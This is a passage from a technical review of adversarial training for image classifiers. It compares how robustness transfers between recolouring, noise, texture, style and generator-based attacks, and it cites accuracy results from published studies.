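The network trained on the average loss matched the ReColorAdv-trained network against ReColorAdv, kept about four fifths of the L∞-trained network's accuracy against noise, and had the same clean accuracy as the latter. One network can therefore resist both attacks fairly well. Union accuracy over all four attacks was much lower, at 14.7% for the average loss and 21.4% for the largest loss. Both methods take about four times as long as training on one attack. A faster version that picked one attack at random for each training step reached a union accuracy of only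 0.7%.

In this study, ReColorAdv training beat L∞ training against ReColorAdv by about 10 points. L∞ training did better in 2019, which may have been due to that particular network and training schedule. The one-way transfer appeared in both studies. Here, the L∞-trained network scored 54.5% against ReColorAdv, while the ReColorAdv-trained network scored 8.5% against L∞ noise.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found a better defence against ReColorAdv than training on it. Their perceptual adversarial training allows any change to a picture as long as a neural network's internal activations stay close to those for the original. One version reached 71.0% accuracy against ReColorAdv without training on recoloured images, although clean accuracy fell to 82.4%. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, caution that the changes allowed in perceptual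 training include a large part of those allowed by the test attacks, so this is a weaker case of transfer than it may look.

### Pixel-by-pixel changes or small changes

Laidlaw and Feizi explain the transfer between ReColorAdv and L∞ noise by pointing out that both attacks work pixel by pixel, while StAdv moves parts of the picture around. This fits the poor transfer between StAdv and ReColorAdv. But the similarity is symmetrical, so by itself it would predict transfer in both directions. Large hue shifts also contradict the explanation, because they too change a picture pixel by pixel, yet L∞ training hardly helps against them.

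A better explanation may be that ReColorAdv's colour changes are small. A recolouring that moves no channel by more than 8 levels is also an allowed L∞ perturbation, so L∞ training covers it. But few L∞ perturbations are recolourings. L∞ noise can make one of two identical pixels redder and the other greener. No colour mapping can do that, whatever its limits, so ReColorAdv training never includes such images.

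Dai and colleagues state the general rule. Let $L_S(f)$ be a model's expected worst-case loss over the changes used in training and $L_T(f)$ its loss over those used in testing. If every test change is also a training change, then

$$L_T(f)\le L_S(f),$$

and low loss in training guarantees low loss in the test, apart from the usual gap between training pictures and new ones. Otherwise there is no such guarantee. The paper bounds the possible increase in loss by a quantity called variation, the average over pictures of the largest distance between the model's internal features for any two allowed versions of the same picture:

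$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Here $h$ turns a picture into features and $T(x)$ is the set of test versions of picture $x$. Up to a constant that depends on the loss function and the final classifying layer, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$ can't exceed $V(h,T)$. A ReColorAdv-trained network could have features that stay nearly fixed under smooth recolouring but change a lot under noise. The bound would then allow the kind of failure shown in the table, though neither study measured how much these networks' features vary.

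The subset rule cannot fully explain why L∞ training protects against ReColorAdv, because ReColorAdv can move a channel by 20 or 30 levels and so often leaves the L∞ ball. L∞ training must also protect against some recolourings outside the ball. This is probably because noise can push each pixel in whichever direction harms the classifier most, while a smooth recolouring pushes similarly coloured pixels the same way. If brightening one red pixel hurts the classifier and brightening its neighbour helps, the two effects partly cancel, so a uniform shift of 25 levels may do less damage than noise of 8 levels.

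The RGB version of ReColorAdv fits this account. Its limit of about 25 levels is three times the L∞ limit, yet the L∞-trained network scored 74.9% against it, only 10 points below its clean accuracy. The same network scored 50.6% against the CIELUV version, which allows larger RGB changes in colours where the eye is less sensitive to them. L∞-trained networks in the other studies scored only 16.5% against ACE, which allows much larger changes, and 8.4% against hue and saturation shifts.

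Accuracy falls as the permitted colour change grows, as the size explanation predicts. But these figures come from different networks and attacks, and the permitted maximum is only a rough guide to the typical change. Details of the set-up also matter, since Zhao and colleagues measured only 20.1% accuracy for their L∞-trained network against ReColorAdv, compared with 50.6% here. A cleaner test would be to raise ReColorAdv's limits gradually against a single L∞-trained network.

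### Matching the strength of attacks

Testers need to vary the limits in every cross-attack table. If they pair a strong version of one attack with a weak version of another, robustness may seem to transfer in only one direction simply because one test was easier. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, studied this with L∞, L2 and L1 noise, changes to a picture's JPEG code, and elastic deformation, which shifts pixels along a smooth field much as StAdv does. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and tested them on 32 combinations of attack type and size.

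Their rule is to test each attack over a range of sizes. At the smallest size, an adversarially trained network should do about as well as an ordinary network does on clean pictures. At the largest, the attack should either cut accuracy substantially despite adversarial training or alter pictures enough to confuse people. To show why the range matters, they made a table without the smaller elastic, L1 and JPEG attacks and the larger L∞ and L2 attacks. The full table showed that training on other attacks protected against weak elastic deformations, but in the reduced table it seemed to give almost no protection against elastic deformation.

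The opposite mistake is also possible. A follow-up benchmark, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of an L2-trained network that seems to resist small elastic deformations but fails on large ones. Testing at a single size could therefore lead to either conclusion about the same network.

The benchmark puts attacks on a common scale by comparing each network with the best that adversarial training can do. For an attack $A$ of size $\varepsilon$, Kang and colleagues train networks against $A$ at various sizes and record the best accuracy any of them achieves, which they call $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$. A network $M$ then gets the score

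$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

A score near 100 means the network does about as well as networks trained for that attack. Kang and colleagues choose the six sizes separately for each attack so that the ATA values fall over a similar range, from about 85% to a low figure. Attacks of the same nominal size can differ in strength. At size 16, for example, the best accuracy is 40.1% against L∞ noise and 22.5% against elastic deformation.

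Neither paper by Kang and colleagues includes a recolouring attack, and both ReColorAdv tables test only one size per attack. Still, a rough version of the same correction is possible. Dividing a network's score on a held-out attack by the score of the network trained on that attack gives these ratios:

| Dataset and network | L∞-trained, tested on ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv-trained, tested on L∞ |
|---|---|---|
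| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 (2019) | 110% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (2020) | 84% | 17% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 (2020) | 54% | 0.4% |

The imbalance remains after the correction in all three cases. It is most extreme on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes, where the L∞-trained network scored 37.5% against ReColorAdv and the ReColorAdv-trained network scored 0.2% against noise.

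The ImageNet-100 result is also the best controlled, because Laidlaw and colleagues matched the attacks by how visible they were. They showed online workers an original and an attacked picture for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and asked whether the two were the same. Some pairs were identical, and workers called only 4.1% of those different. The team used about 14,000 answers to set small, medium and large limits for each attack, so that the medium versions were about equally noticeable. The ImageNet-100 tests used the medium versions.

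Matching by visibility compares attacks that people would notice about equally often, while matching by ATA compares attacks that are about equally hard to defend against. The one-way transfer appears under both the visibility match and the rough correction for difficulty, so a poor choice of limits probably didn't cause it. Each attack was tested at only one size, so these results don't show whether ReColorAdv training protects against very weak noise, or how strong recolouring must be before L∞ training stops protecting against it.

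### When more training on one attack hurts against others

In the transfer study by Kang and colleagues, training on elastic deformations of size 4 or more generally improved accuracy against deformations in that size range and reduced it against every other kind of attack. This happened across a range of training sizes, so it can't be an accident of how the attacks were matched.

Increasing the size of the elastic deformations used in training from 2 to 8 raised the networks' UAR score against elastic deformation from 68 to 91, but lowered their score against L∞ noise from 37 to 31. An undefended network scored 7.3 against L∞ noise, so the robustness from elastic training did transfer to some extent.

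L∞ training showed the same pattern. Raising its limit from 4 to 16 increased the L∞ score from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average over six held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. L2 training transferred better, with an average of up to 50.7. Training on L∞ and L2 noise together reached 50.9 but took twice as much computation.

Joint training on L∞ noise and elastic deformation worked tolerably when the attacks were small. With limits of 4 for noise and 2 for deformation, the jointly trained network scored 68 against noise and 63 against deformation, a few points below the networks trained on each attack alone. With limits of 16 and 8, it scored 69 and 43, while the networks trained on a single attack each scored about 90 against that attack.

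Fog, one of the benchmark's held-out attacks, is similar to a large recolouring. It covers the picture with a pale, uneven haze and optimises the haze's pattern. Kang and colleagues found that L2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog. This is consistent with the idea that Lp training helps little against large, broad changes in colour and brightness, although fog also hides part of the picture, which recolouring does not.

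### New colours in a 2025 fine-tuning test

A more recent experiment tested transfer between colours. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks for three epochs each on ImageNet pictures, half of which carried a semi-transparent pattern of nested polygons. The first network was trained with a single pattern in one colour scheme, the second with the same pattern in two colour schemes, and the third with random patterns in both schemes. The patterns did not adapt to the network, so this was data augmentation rather than adversarial training.

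The networks' robustness transferred well to new shapes. On two patterns with unfamiliar polygons in a familiar colour scheme, all three networks misclassified fewer than 16% of the pictures they had classified correctly without a pattern, while the original ResNet-50 misclassified 38.7% and 46.8%. Rotating the pattern or making it more opaque also did little harm. Their accuracy on clean pictures was between 75% and 77%, compared with 80.0% for the original network.

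All three networks performed worse on a new colour scheme. The network trained on one scheme got worse by the most, and the one trained on random patterns in two schemes was the most robust, outperforming the others by 18% on patterns whose shape and colours were both new. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that networks learn to ignore shape changes and colour changes separately, and that robustness to colour requires varied colours in training.

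The experiment is only loosely comparable to ReColorAdv, because the coloured polygons lay on top of the picture and partly hid it, and the tests of the fine-tuned networks changed only the overlay. A network that learns to recognise pictures behind a red pattern but not behind a blue one has failed to generalise across overlay colours, which is a different task from recognising a frog that has been recoloured blue.

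## Training on texture-transfer and style attacks

ReColorAdv gives all pixels of one colour the same new colour, so it can't put stripes on a plain wall. A texture attack can, because it transfers the surface pattern of one image to another without changing the objects' shapes or positions. Only one study seems to have adversarially trained a classifier on such an attack, in a small experiment reported in an appendix.

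### How tAdv adds a texture

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the texture attack tAdv and a recolouring attack, cAdv, which changes a photograph's colours by steering a colourisation network. tAdv borrows texture from another picture. A random picture works but leaves obvious marks, while a random picture from the target class, the one the attacker wants the classifier to choose, leaves fainter ones. The best source is the picture in the target class whose network features are closest to the victim picture's, because the two textures are already similar.

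To measure texture, the attack uses VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs. Each channel in a layer of VGG19 is a map of how strongly one pattern, such as a thin diagonal line, appears at each place in the picture. For a layer $m$ and a coarser layer $n$, tAdv computes a table of correlations called a cross-layer Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij}^{m,n}(I)=\sum_p f_i^m(p)\,\big(Uf_j^n\big)(p).$$

Here $f_i^m(p)$ is the strength of pattern $i$ at position $p$, and $U$ enlarges the coarser map to the size of the finer one. An entry is large when two patterns tend to occur in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, so matching it can transfer the texture of a tiger's fur without the tiger's shape.

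The texture loss compares the matrices of the victim picture $I_v$ and the texture source $I_t$, over pairs of adjacent layers:

$$L_{\text{texture}}=\sum_{(m,n)}\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)-G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_t)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)\big)},$$

where $C$ is the number of channels in layer $n$. The attack changes the pixels of $I_v$ to minimise $\alpha L_{\text{texture}}+\beta L_{\text{adv}}$. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. With the standard weights, $\alpha=250$ and $\beta=0.001$, most of the gradient comes from the texture loss.

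Unlike ordinary style transfer, tAdv has no content loss to keep the result close to the original picture. It also has no limit on pixel changes. Instead, it starts from the original and stops early, either after 14 optimisation steps or after up to three rounds of 14, ending once the classifier's confidence in the wrong class exceeds 0.9. This is awkward for adversarial training because the min-max objective assumes a fixed set of allowed changes, which tAdv's stopping rule does not define.

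The standard version of the attack made an undefended ResNet-50 classify about 98% of pictures as the attacker's target class. People who saw an altered picture and its original for three seconds picked the altered one as real 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### tAdv against an adversarially trained network

Bhattad and colleagues made their adversarial pictures on the ResNet-50 and then tested them on two ResNet-152 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The standard tAdv pictures fooled the ordinary network 10.9% of the time and the adversarially trained one 2.1% of the time. For the strongest version, the rates were 22.3% and 6.9%. Adversarial training gave no consistent protection against cAdv, whose versions fooled the ordinary network on 6.5% to 17.4% of pictures and the adversarially trained one on 10.0% to 19.4%.

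These low rates for tAdv are not good evidence of robustness, because the attack had no access to the network it was targeting. The rates also seem to count only pictures that the network put in the attacker's chosen class, so a picture put in another wrong class would count as a failed attack.

The contrast with cAdv may still be meaningful, because tAdv adds fine detail, which makes it more like Lp noise than cAdv's smooth changes are. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut the standard attack's success on the ResNet-50 from 99.0% to 32.9%.

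### Style as channel means and spreads

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, describe style more simply, by the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel. Their attack passes a picture through the first layers of a VGG-19 network to get features $B$. It then rescales each channel $c$ around its mean $\mu_c$:

$$B'_{hwc}=e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\,(B_{hwc}-\mu_c)+e^{\tau^\mu_c}\,\mu_c,\qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|,\,|\tau^\mu_c|\le \ln 1.5.$$

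The mean and the spread of a channel can each grow by half or shrink to two thirds, but the arrangement of high and low values across the picture stays the same. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into a picture. It learned to do this by giving one picture the style of another from the same class. The attack searches for the values of $\tau$ that most mislead the classifier, while a content loss penalises features that the decoder can't reproduce.

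L∞ training helped little against this attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 77.8% clean accuracy and 41.4% under PGD, but only 7.1% under the style attack. A TRADES network's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 8.6%. Encoding and decoding the pictures without changing their style lowered each network's accuracy by less than one point, so the decoder's errors do not explain the large drops. The style attack changed pixel values by up to about 69 of 255 levels on the first network, far more than the L∞ limit of 8.

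### Adversarial training on tAdv and on style

Xu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ noise, tAdv and their own style attack. For the style attack, the min-max objective uses the altered image $d(a_\tau(e(x)))$, where $e$ denotes the VGG-19 layers, $a_\tau$ the rescaling and $d$ the decoder. The inner search is over $\tau$.

For tAdv, they drew a random training picture as the texture source, the choice Bhattad and colleagues found most visible. The table gives clean accuracy, then each attack's success rate on 1,000 test pictures, so lower is better in the last four columns.

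| Training attack | Clean accuracy | tAdv | Style attack | L∞ noise | Hue and saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 62.2% |
| tAdv | 76.9% | 66.2% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| Style attack | 82.4% | 92.7% | 73.3% | 92.7% | 48.3% |
| L∞ noise | 78.1% | 78.8% | 94.0% | 44.2% | 65.1% |

The tAdv-trained network kept between 26% and 34% accuracy against tAdv, and the style-trained network kept between 22% and 27% against the style attack. These are ranges because the attack success rates may or may not include pictures that a network already got wrong without an attack.

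Robustness to tAdv and to noise transferred in both directions, unlike robustness to ReColorAdv. Training on tAdv cut the success rate of L∞ noise by 37 points, slightly more than it cut tAdv's own. Training on noise cut tAdv's success rate by 21 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the spaces of the two attacks partly overlap, which is plausible because tAdv, like noise, changes pixels individually.

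However, the settings leave some doubt about how much texture this version of tAdv transferred. Xu and colleagues give 500 as the "adversarial weight", whereas Bhattad and colleagues used weights of that size for the texture loss and about 0.001 for the adversarial loss. If 500 was the weight on the adversarial loss, the changes to the training pictures may have been closer to unbounded noise than to borrowed texture. The noise test was also fairly mild, with a limit of 4/255 instead of the usual 8/255.

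Almost no robustness transferred between the style attack and noise. The style-trained network kept only 6% or 7% accuracy against noise, and the noise-trained network kept 5% or 6% against the style attack. Like the style attack, noise affects the mean and spread of each channel. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that L2 and L∞ attacks make these statistics vary less from picture to picture. But noise can also rearrange the values within a channel, which the style attack never does, so training on style changes does not prepare a network for that part of the damage.

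Style training reduced the success rate of hue and saturation shifts by 14 points. This fits Xu and colleagues' observation that changing only the channel means mostly alters the background and overall colour tone. The tAdv-trained network seems to have become more vulnerable to these shifts, but if the success rates include images the network misclassifies without any attack, its 15-point loss of clean accuracy would more than explain the increase.

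Xu and colleagues call the study preliminary, and the style-trained network probably could have done better. It trained for 25 epochs, compared with 100 for the other two, because each attack took 400 steps. Cutting this to 50 steps raised the attack's success rate from 73.3% to 83.2%, but results with 200 and 400 steps were almost the same. The rate fell to 66.4% for a deeper network trained with 200 steps. The noise-trained network's clean accuracy is also about nine points below what Mądry and colleagues reached with a wider network, so the clean-accuracy losses in the table may be larger than necessary.

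### A style-guided defence inside the L∞ ball

Despite its title, the method that Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) propose in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* does not train on pictures with a visibly different style. For each training picture $x$ it picks a target picture $x_t$ from another class and computes

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\alpha L_{\text{style}}+\gamma L_{\text{content}}+\beta L_{\text{class}}.$$

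The style loss compares Gram matrices, the content loss compares features directly, and the class loss pushes the classifier towards the target's label. The attack then takes a single step, $\bar x=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{adv}})$, with $\varepsilon$ set to 8 of 255 levels. The style loss influences the direction of the noise, but no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the usual L∞ limit.

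The classifier trains on $\bar x$ with the correct label $y$. Its objective combines the ordinary classification loss with a margin loss on its features $F$:

$$w_1\max\big\{\|F(x)-F(\bar x)\|-\|F(x)-F(x_t)\|+m,\;0\big\}+w_2\,L(\theta,\bar x,y).$$

The margin loss reaches zero when the attacked picture is closer to its original than the target is, by at least $m$.

On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained this way had 93.3% clean accuracy and 78.5% accuracy against 100-step PGD, compared with 85.7% and 44.8% for standard L∞ training. Naseer and colleagues give no separate score for their own style-guided attack. They tested the network on noise, occlusion and common image corruptions, but not on tAdv or any other attack that can change style freely, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network's robustness extends to such attacks. When each of the three attack losses was used alone, the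 style loss gave the least robustness.

The score of 78.5% may also be inflated, because the 2020 defence combined single-step attacks with label smoothing, which trains a model towards less than full confidence in the correct class. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) show in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that this combination can cause gradient masking. They deliberately built a network with this flaw, and it scored 72.9% against 100-step PGD but 29.7% against an attack guided by a second network.

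The 2022 paper does not retest the 2020 defence. The 2020 paper had checked for masking, for example by confirming that repeated steps did more damage than a single step, but such checks can miss masking. Feature Scattering, another defence, generally passes them, yet its accuracy was 68.6% under PGD and 40.9% under the guided attack.

### Worst-case style and random style

Many other methods train on style changes, usually to prepare a network for unfamiliar pictures rather than for an attacker. Most build on adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which gives the features $c$ of one picture the channel means and standard deviations of another picture's features $s$:

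$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

Random stylisation takes $\mu(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$ from a randomly chosen picture, often a painting. Worst-case style training searches for the values that most harm the current model.

*Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces AdvBN, which uses six steps of PGD to search for worst-case changes to the channel means and standard deviations at one layer. It then trains the later layers on both the original and the altered features. Training needs no decoder, because the altered features go straight to the next layer. The limits on the changes are loose enough that PGD can erase a channel completely. When Shu and colleagues decoded some altered features for inspection, a dog had lost the texture of its fur and a zebra had lost its stripes, so the zebra's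 label may no longer be correct.

Shu and colleagues compared AdvBN with random stylisation and L∞ training, using ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | ImageNet photographs with Instagram filters | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2% | 24.1% |
| L∞ noise | 68.2% | 25.3% |
| Random stylisation | 68.5% | 26.9% |
| AdvBN | 69.5% | 27.9% |

AdvBN did best, but it beat random stylisation by only one point. AutoAugment, a set of ordinary image edits with no inner attack, scored even higher on the filtered photographs, at 70.1%. All the networks were tested on the same fixed pictures, so these scores don't measure robustness to an attacker who adapts to the network.

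Worst-case style training has continued in 2026, but mainly for this kind of generalisation. *SRasP* (2026) uses it to help classifiers learn new classes from a few examples, and *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) adapts it to microscope images from different laboratory batches. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) applies it to image segmentation, on the grounds that pixel noise is easy to filter out and does not resemble realistic changes in lighting or material. Shapira and colleagues do train against attackers, but they work on face recognition and use edits from a generator.

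There is little evidence that random stylisation protects against attacks. *HAD-GAN* (2019) proposed it as a defence, replacing each picture's texture with that of a random painting. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), training on pictures with separately restyled segments made a convolutional segmentation network much more robust to one-step noise. But raising the noise limit reduced accuracy almost no further, which suggests that the attack was too weak to measure robustness properly.

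Training on randomly stylised pictures may do little against colour attacks. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) tested twelve defences on pictures whose hue and saturation had been shifted to fool a different network. Shape-ResNet, which was trained on randomly stylised pictures, did worst, with an error rate of 49.6% compared with 6.7% on clean pictures.

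## Training image classifiers on generator-edited images

The style attack of Xu and colleagues rescales statistics of a picture's features and uses a decoder to turn the features back into a picture. A generative model allows much larger changes, such as moving the camera in a bedroom, replacing the furniture or putting make-up on a face, and the result often still looks like a photograph. Between 2018 and 2021, five research groups trained models on adversarial pictures made with generative models. The earliest results suggested that such training raises clean accuracy but gives little robustness to Lp noise, though later results only partly support this.

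### Searching among codes

A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and nearby codes usually give similar pictures. Researchers call the set of pictures $G$ can produce its manifold and use it as a stand-in for the set of natural pictures, although no generator matches that set exactly. An on-manifold adversarial example is a picture on the manifold that keeps its correct label but fools the classifier.

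Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a training method on such examples. The program encodes a training picture $x$ as a code $z$, so that $G(z)$ is close to $x$. It then searches for the small shift $\zeta$ in the code that raises the classifier's loss most, decodes the shifted code, and trains the classifier on the result with the original label:

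$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\,G(z+\zeta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The search follows the gradient, which passes back through the classifier and then the generator to the code. Stutz and colleagues trained generators whose codes have ten numbers. The search can change each number by up to $\eta=0.3$ but must keep it between −2 and 2, so that the code stays in the region the generator learned to decode. Some of the edits removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

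The limit $\eta$ applies to the code, not the pixels. The same shift of 0.3 might thicken a pen stroke with one generator and replace an object with another, so scores against latent attacks are not comparable between studies.

Other designs restrict the edit differently. *SemanticAdv* (2019) edits one attribute at a time, using a generator that takes attributes as input. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also looks for adjustable transformations that fool classifiers. Both aim to attack trained models, whereas the five studies here use the edits for training. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) changes only the part of the code that controls fine detail. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) limits the number of search steps.

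### Reconstruction error

Several of these studies use StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN has no encoder to convert a photograph into a code $z$, so researchers must either train one or find each photograph's code by gradient descent. *Robust Training Using Natural Transformation* (2021) describes the reconstructions from both methods as far from ideal, especially at high resolution. If the reconstruction $G(z)$ already differs from the photograph $x$, the classifier trains on an image with both the reconstruction error and the adversarial edit.

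Stutz and colleagues could measure the effect of a poor generator because one of their datasets, FONTS, has an exact generator. FONTS consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, moved, sheared, scaled and rotated by known formulas. On-manifold training clearly raised clean accuracy on FONTS, especially with few training pictures. With learned generators, the gain was still significant on handwritten characters but shrank on clothing and faces, which the generators reproduced less well.

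*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020) gets around the problem by replacing every photograph in its dataset with a StyleGAN reconstruction, so that each picture has an exact code. Poursaeed and colleagues start from random codes, so they have no photograph to reconstruct. Their generated pictures may still look artificial, and online workers judged only 74.7% of the unedited ones to be real photographs.

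Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, feed the original picture into the generator along with the code, so the generator has to learn only how the picture changes, not how to draw it. Training it requires pairs of pictures in which one is an altered version of the other.

### When an edit changes the label

If an edit turns a 5 into a 6, the training program still labels the image 5, which is now wrong. Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ excludes such edits by requiring that $p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})$ for every other label $y'$, so the original label $y$ must still be the most probable. Nobody can compute these probabilities for natural pictures, so in practice the team trained a separate generator for each class, since a generator trained only on 5s is unlikely to draw a 6.

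They also tried one generator for all classes. Even with $\eta$ reduced from 0.3 to 0.1, some edits changed an image's class. Classifiers trained on these edited images were slightly less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers, so the main benefit of on-manifold training was lost.

Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine part of a StyleGAN code, which mainly sets a face's colour scheme, doesn't affect the label. The assumption is plausible for smiling, one of the four attributes they classify in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They don't name the other three, which they consider sensitive, so readers can't check the assumption for those. CelebA also has a label for pale skin, and changing the colour scheme could easily make that label wrong.

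When Poursaeed and colleagues showed 4,800 pictures with small edits to three workers each, the majority chose the intended label for 99.2% of them. But training generates new pictures as the classifier becomes harder to fool, and these may need larger edits than the ones people checked. The team limits this risk by using only pictures that fool the classifier within ten steps.

Labels can also be wrong before an image is edited. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) asked five people to judge pictures from BigGAN, a generator that draws a requested ImageNet class. The judges found that about 28% of the unedited pictures didn't show the requested class. Dunn and colleagues were only testing existing classifiers and could discard these pictures, but a training program without human judges would use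 them with the wrong labels.

### Why latent edits may not protect against noise

Stutz and colleagues offer an explanation for why on-manifold training raises clean accuracy but not Lp robustness. A well-trained classifier has a low, nearly constant loss on natural pictures, so its loss rises fastest in directions that lead away from them. Noise attacks follow the gradient and therefore leave the manifold almost at a right angle. When they looked for the on-manifold picture closest to a noise-attacked letter, Stutz and colleagues nearly always got the original letter back.

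On-manifold training never includes such noisy pictures. It adds realistic pictures that the classifier gets wrong, much like those it would get wrong in a larger test set. That should improve clean accuracy and leave the classifier as vulnerable to noise as before, and Stutz and colleagues found this on letters, digits and clothing. However, their noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. An attack that strong could hide a small gain in robustness.

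Lin and colleagues tested the rule on more varied images, using a limit of 4/255. Their dataset, OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images in ten broad ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on latent edits with $\eta=0.02$, on L∞ noise, or on both. For the held-out tests, they used attacks from Kang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Latent edits | L∞ noise | Fog | Snow | Elastic |
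|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| L∞ noise | 73.3% | 7.2% | 38.9% | 19.8% | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| Latent edits | 78.1% | 27.5% | 0.3% | 22.4% | 28.4% | 48.7% |
| Both | 78.0% | 20.5% | 37.9% | 31.8% | 51.2% | 56.1% |

Latent training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points but gave no useful protection against L∞ noise. The network kept 21.7% accuracy against a one-step noise attack and 0.3% against a fifty-step attack, so testing with one step alone would have hidden this weakness.

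The latent-trained network's robustness transferred to some other attacks. It withstood fog slightly better than the L∞-trained network and elastic deformation almost as well. Both attacks change broad areas of a picture. It did badly against attacks that add fine patterns. Its accuracy was 5.2% under Gabor noise, which covers a picture in small stripes, and 0.5% under changes to the JPEG code.

Training on both kinds of attack kept nearly all of the L∞ robustness and the gain in clean accuracy, and it outperformed training on either kind alone on every held-out attack tested. The method makes two attacked versions of each picture and adds their losses. This is closer to Laidlaw and colleagues' 2020 joint training than to the failed 2019 attempt, which put recolouring and noise into the same picture.

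The results were more mixed when Lin and colleagues combined latent edits with TRADES instead of ordinary L∞ training. Compared with TRADES alone, the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy against fog by 12.5 points, but lowered accuracy against L∞ noise by 3.5 points and against snow by 1 point.

All of these networks were trained on StyleGAN reconstructions, and their clean accuracy was also measured on reconstructions. On the original photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 67.2% and the latent-trained network's to 73.9%. The L∞-trained network scored 71.1%, although L∞ training usually lowers accuracy. This suggests that both latent and L∞ training helped partly by making networks less sensitive to the difference between reconstructions and photographs. A network trained on the original photographs would be a fairer baseline for judging whether latent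 training improves on ordinary training.

### Searching for an edit or drawing one at random

Gowal and colleagues split each StyleGAN code into a coarse part, which sets features such as pose, and a fine part. Their method, AdvMix, keeps the coarse part of a face's code and replaces the fine part with that of a randomly generated face. It then takes seven gradient steps to adjust the new fine part so that the classifier's loss rises, moving each number by at most 0.03. It does this from five random starting points and trains the classifier on a result with high loss.

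The edit can be large because the fine part comes from another face. The 0.03 limit applies only to how far the search can move from each random starting point.

On the smiling task, AdvMix raised clean accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3%. Accuracy under a stronger version of the attack used in training, with ten starting points, rose from 18.6% to 74.6%. On the other three attributes, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points, and accuracy under attack reached between 48% and 84%. The study supports the first half of the rule but does not address the second, because Gowal and colleagues did not test AdvMix on noise or on other semantic attacks.

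Training on randomly chosen fine parts, without the gradient search, barely helped, and robust accuracy stayed within five points of the ordinary network's on all four attributes. L∞ training did far better, scoring 60.9% on the smiling task with a noise limit of 4/255. These are two-class tasks, though, so a classifier that always gave the same answer could not be fooled and could still get about half the pictures right.

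In a test with coloured digits, searching for edits helped only when the generator's training data was mostly one colour. The team trained a generator on digits, 99.9% of them red, then used its edits to train a simple linear classifier and tested it on red, green and blue digits. Accuracy was 53.6% with random edits and 85.0% with searched edits, because random draws hardly ever produced the rarer colours. With a generator trained on all three colours equally, random edits did slightly better, at 88.6% compared with 85.1%.

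Wong and Kolter found a smaller difference between random and searched edits. They trained their generator on CIFAR-10 pictures paired with corrupted copies. The twelve corruptions included fog, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast, all at the highest severity. The generator $g$ defines the allowed versions of a picture as

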